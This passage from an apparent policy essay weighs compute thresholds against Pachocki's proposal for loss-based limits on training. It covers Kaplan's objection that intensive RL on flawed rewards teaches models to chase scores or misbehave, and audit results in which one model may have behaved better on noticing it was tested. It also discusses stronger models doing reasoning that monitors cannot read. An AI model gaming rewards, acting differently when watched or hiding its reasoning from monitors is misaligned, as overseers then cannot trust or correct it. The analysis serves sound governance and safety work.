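Most of the evidence since 2024 has strengthened Hooker's case. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would not have met California's threshold by themselves. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

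Lowering a threshold helps only for a while. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. With the older estimate of 2.8-fold a year, it offsets a little over two years. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because it covers more runs that are far behind the frontier. Regulators would need to revise Hooker's moving threshold regularly, and could lower it as methods improve or raise it as weak models use more compute.

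Anthropic's disclosure also worried people who want international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them is monitored, backslashN adds. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. One commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

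In another reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic said "most" models, which leaves room for its largest ones to have used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are guesses, because Anthropic published no figures for individual models, but the distinction between most models and the largest ones is useful. If developers reach new levels of capability with their biggest runs, a compute threshold can catch the first model to reach each level, even if it misses many other capable models. It would not warn a regulator about later models that match the first with less compute.

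A compute filter is therefore still useful for finding out early that a large run exists. It no longer works well for identifying models that might be dangerous, and a regulator who assumes a run is safe because it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is making a serious mistake.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

A limit on training needs a more accurate measure than a filter does, because a false alarm under a limit stops a run, while one from a filter only starts an inquiry. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

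机器之心 gives two more of his reasons for preferring loss, besides that it doesn't hit a ceiling and can serve as a warning of untested abilities. Loss summarises many abilities in a single number, and developers can measure it before RL begins, which is when some risks may first appear.

Loss reflects better algorithms, which compute does not. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Don't Worry About the Vase, which quotes the comment, also reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

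OpenAI's history is the best available evidence against relying on the limit alone. Between GPT-4o and o3, its main models behaved roughly as if their loss had been capped at 0.90, yet their AECI scores still rose faster than Anthropic's long-run rate. The first large gains from RL may not be repeatable, but a cap would give developers a strong reason to look for more.

Ivanov concludes from his open models that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.75 times the normal speed. He is unsure whether this would hold for closed frontier models once a cap made post-training the only way to make progress. He also notes that halving the pace might be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowing.

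### Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. His first objection to a limit based on loss is that, as in the worked example, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. He also expects developers to let the reported figure drift, as the previous section described.

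His third objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous, because developers who couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into RL, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. According to 机器之心, he explained that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards), and that a flaw in just one reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. More intense training makes the damage worse. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments of this kind.

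In support, Kaplan published results from automated alignment audits of four models that were post-trained in the same batch. The scores measure misaligned behaviour, so lower is better. 机器之心 lists the models by the size and strength of their base models.

| Model | Misaligned-behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

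The score falls by 16% from the weakest base model to the strongest. Kaplan takes this, together with experience from several generations of Claude, as preliminary evidence that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

Even if the scores are accurate, they don't establish his objection, because they compare stronger and weaker base models after similar post-training. His objection is about replacing a better base model with more RL. To test it, a developer would have to train a large base model with a little RL and a small one with a lot of RL until both reached the same capability score, then audit both. Four models from one company can't replace that experiment. The mechanism is still plausible, since flawed rewards are a known problem and more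 optimisation makes the problem worse.

A stronger base model may also be harder to monitor, because monitors often read a model's written reasoning and a stronger model may be able to do more of its thinking without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found such a trend as loss fell. According to 机器之心, he also acknowledges that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. He responds that monitor models can get stronger too. He considers unrestricted RL more dangerous, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a direct comparison of the two risks.

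### Measures to use alongside loss

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a capability index such as the ECI, measured after post-training;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work humans still oversee.

These measures are closer to what people fear, but most of them require a finished model and access to it. A developer could measure loss weeks earlier, before RL has made the model more capable. The choice is partly between a late measurement that is fairly accurate and an early one that can be wrong by more than a year of progress.

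Kaplan's enforcement arrangements would reduce the drawbacks of waiting for the finished model. Embedded evaluators would test internal models before release, and a developer would wait a number of days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. The tests would come too late to prevent the training but early enough to affect what the model does next. The wait has to be long enough to run the tests, which is a constraint if hazardous abilities only show up in day-long projects.

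Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They consider it good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI. They think it's plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems despite the cap.

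Their other main worry is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Developers would keep finding better algorithms. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a developer could use them all at once when the limit ended. Lorica reports that Anthropic also raised the problem of overhang.

At Ivanov's rates, the open frontier would gain about 6.7 index points in six months without a cap and about 3.5 with one. The other 3.2 points might arrive very quickly afterwards if research had continued in the meantime.

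Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, which does net harm only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it. They think the gap left by RL makes the proposal incomplete, but that a working standard could give companies a basis for adding limits on post-training. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining algorithms. They also want a reasonable third party, which Pachocki's post doesn't name, to decide whether companies have complied.
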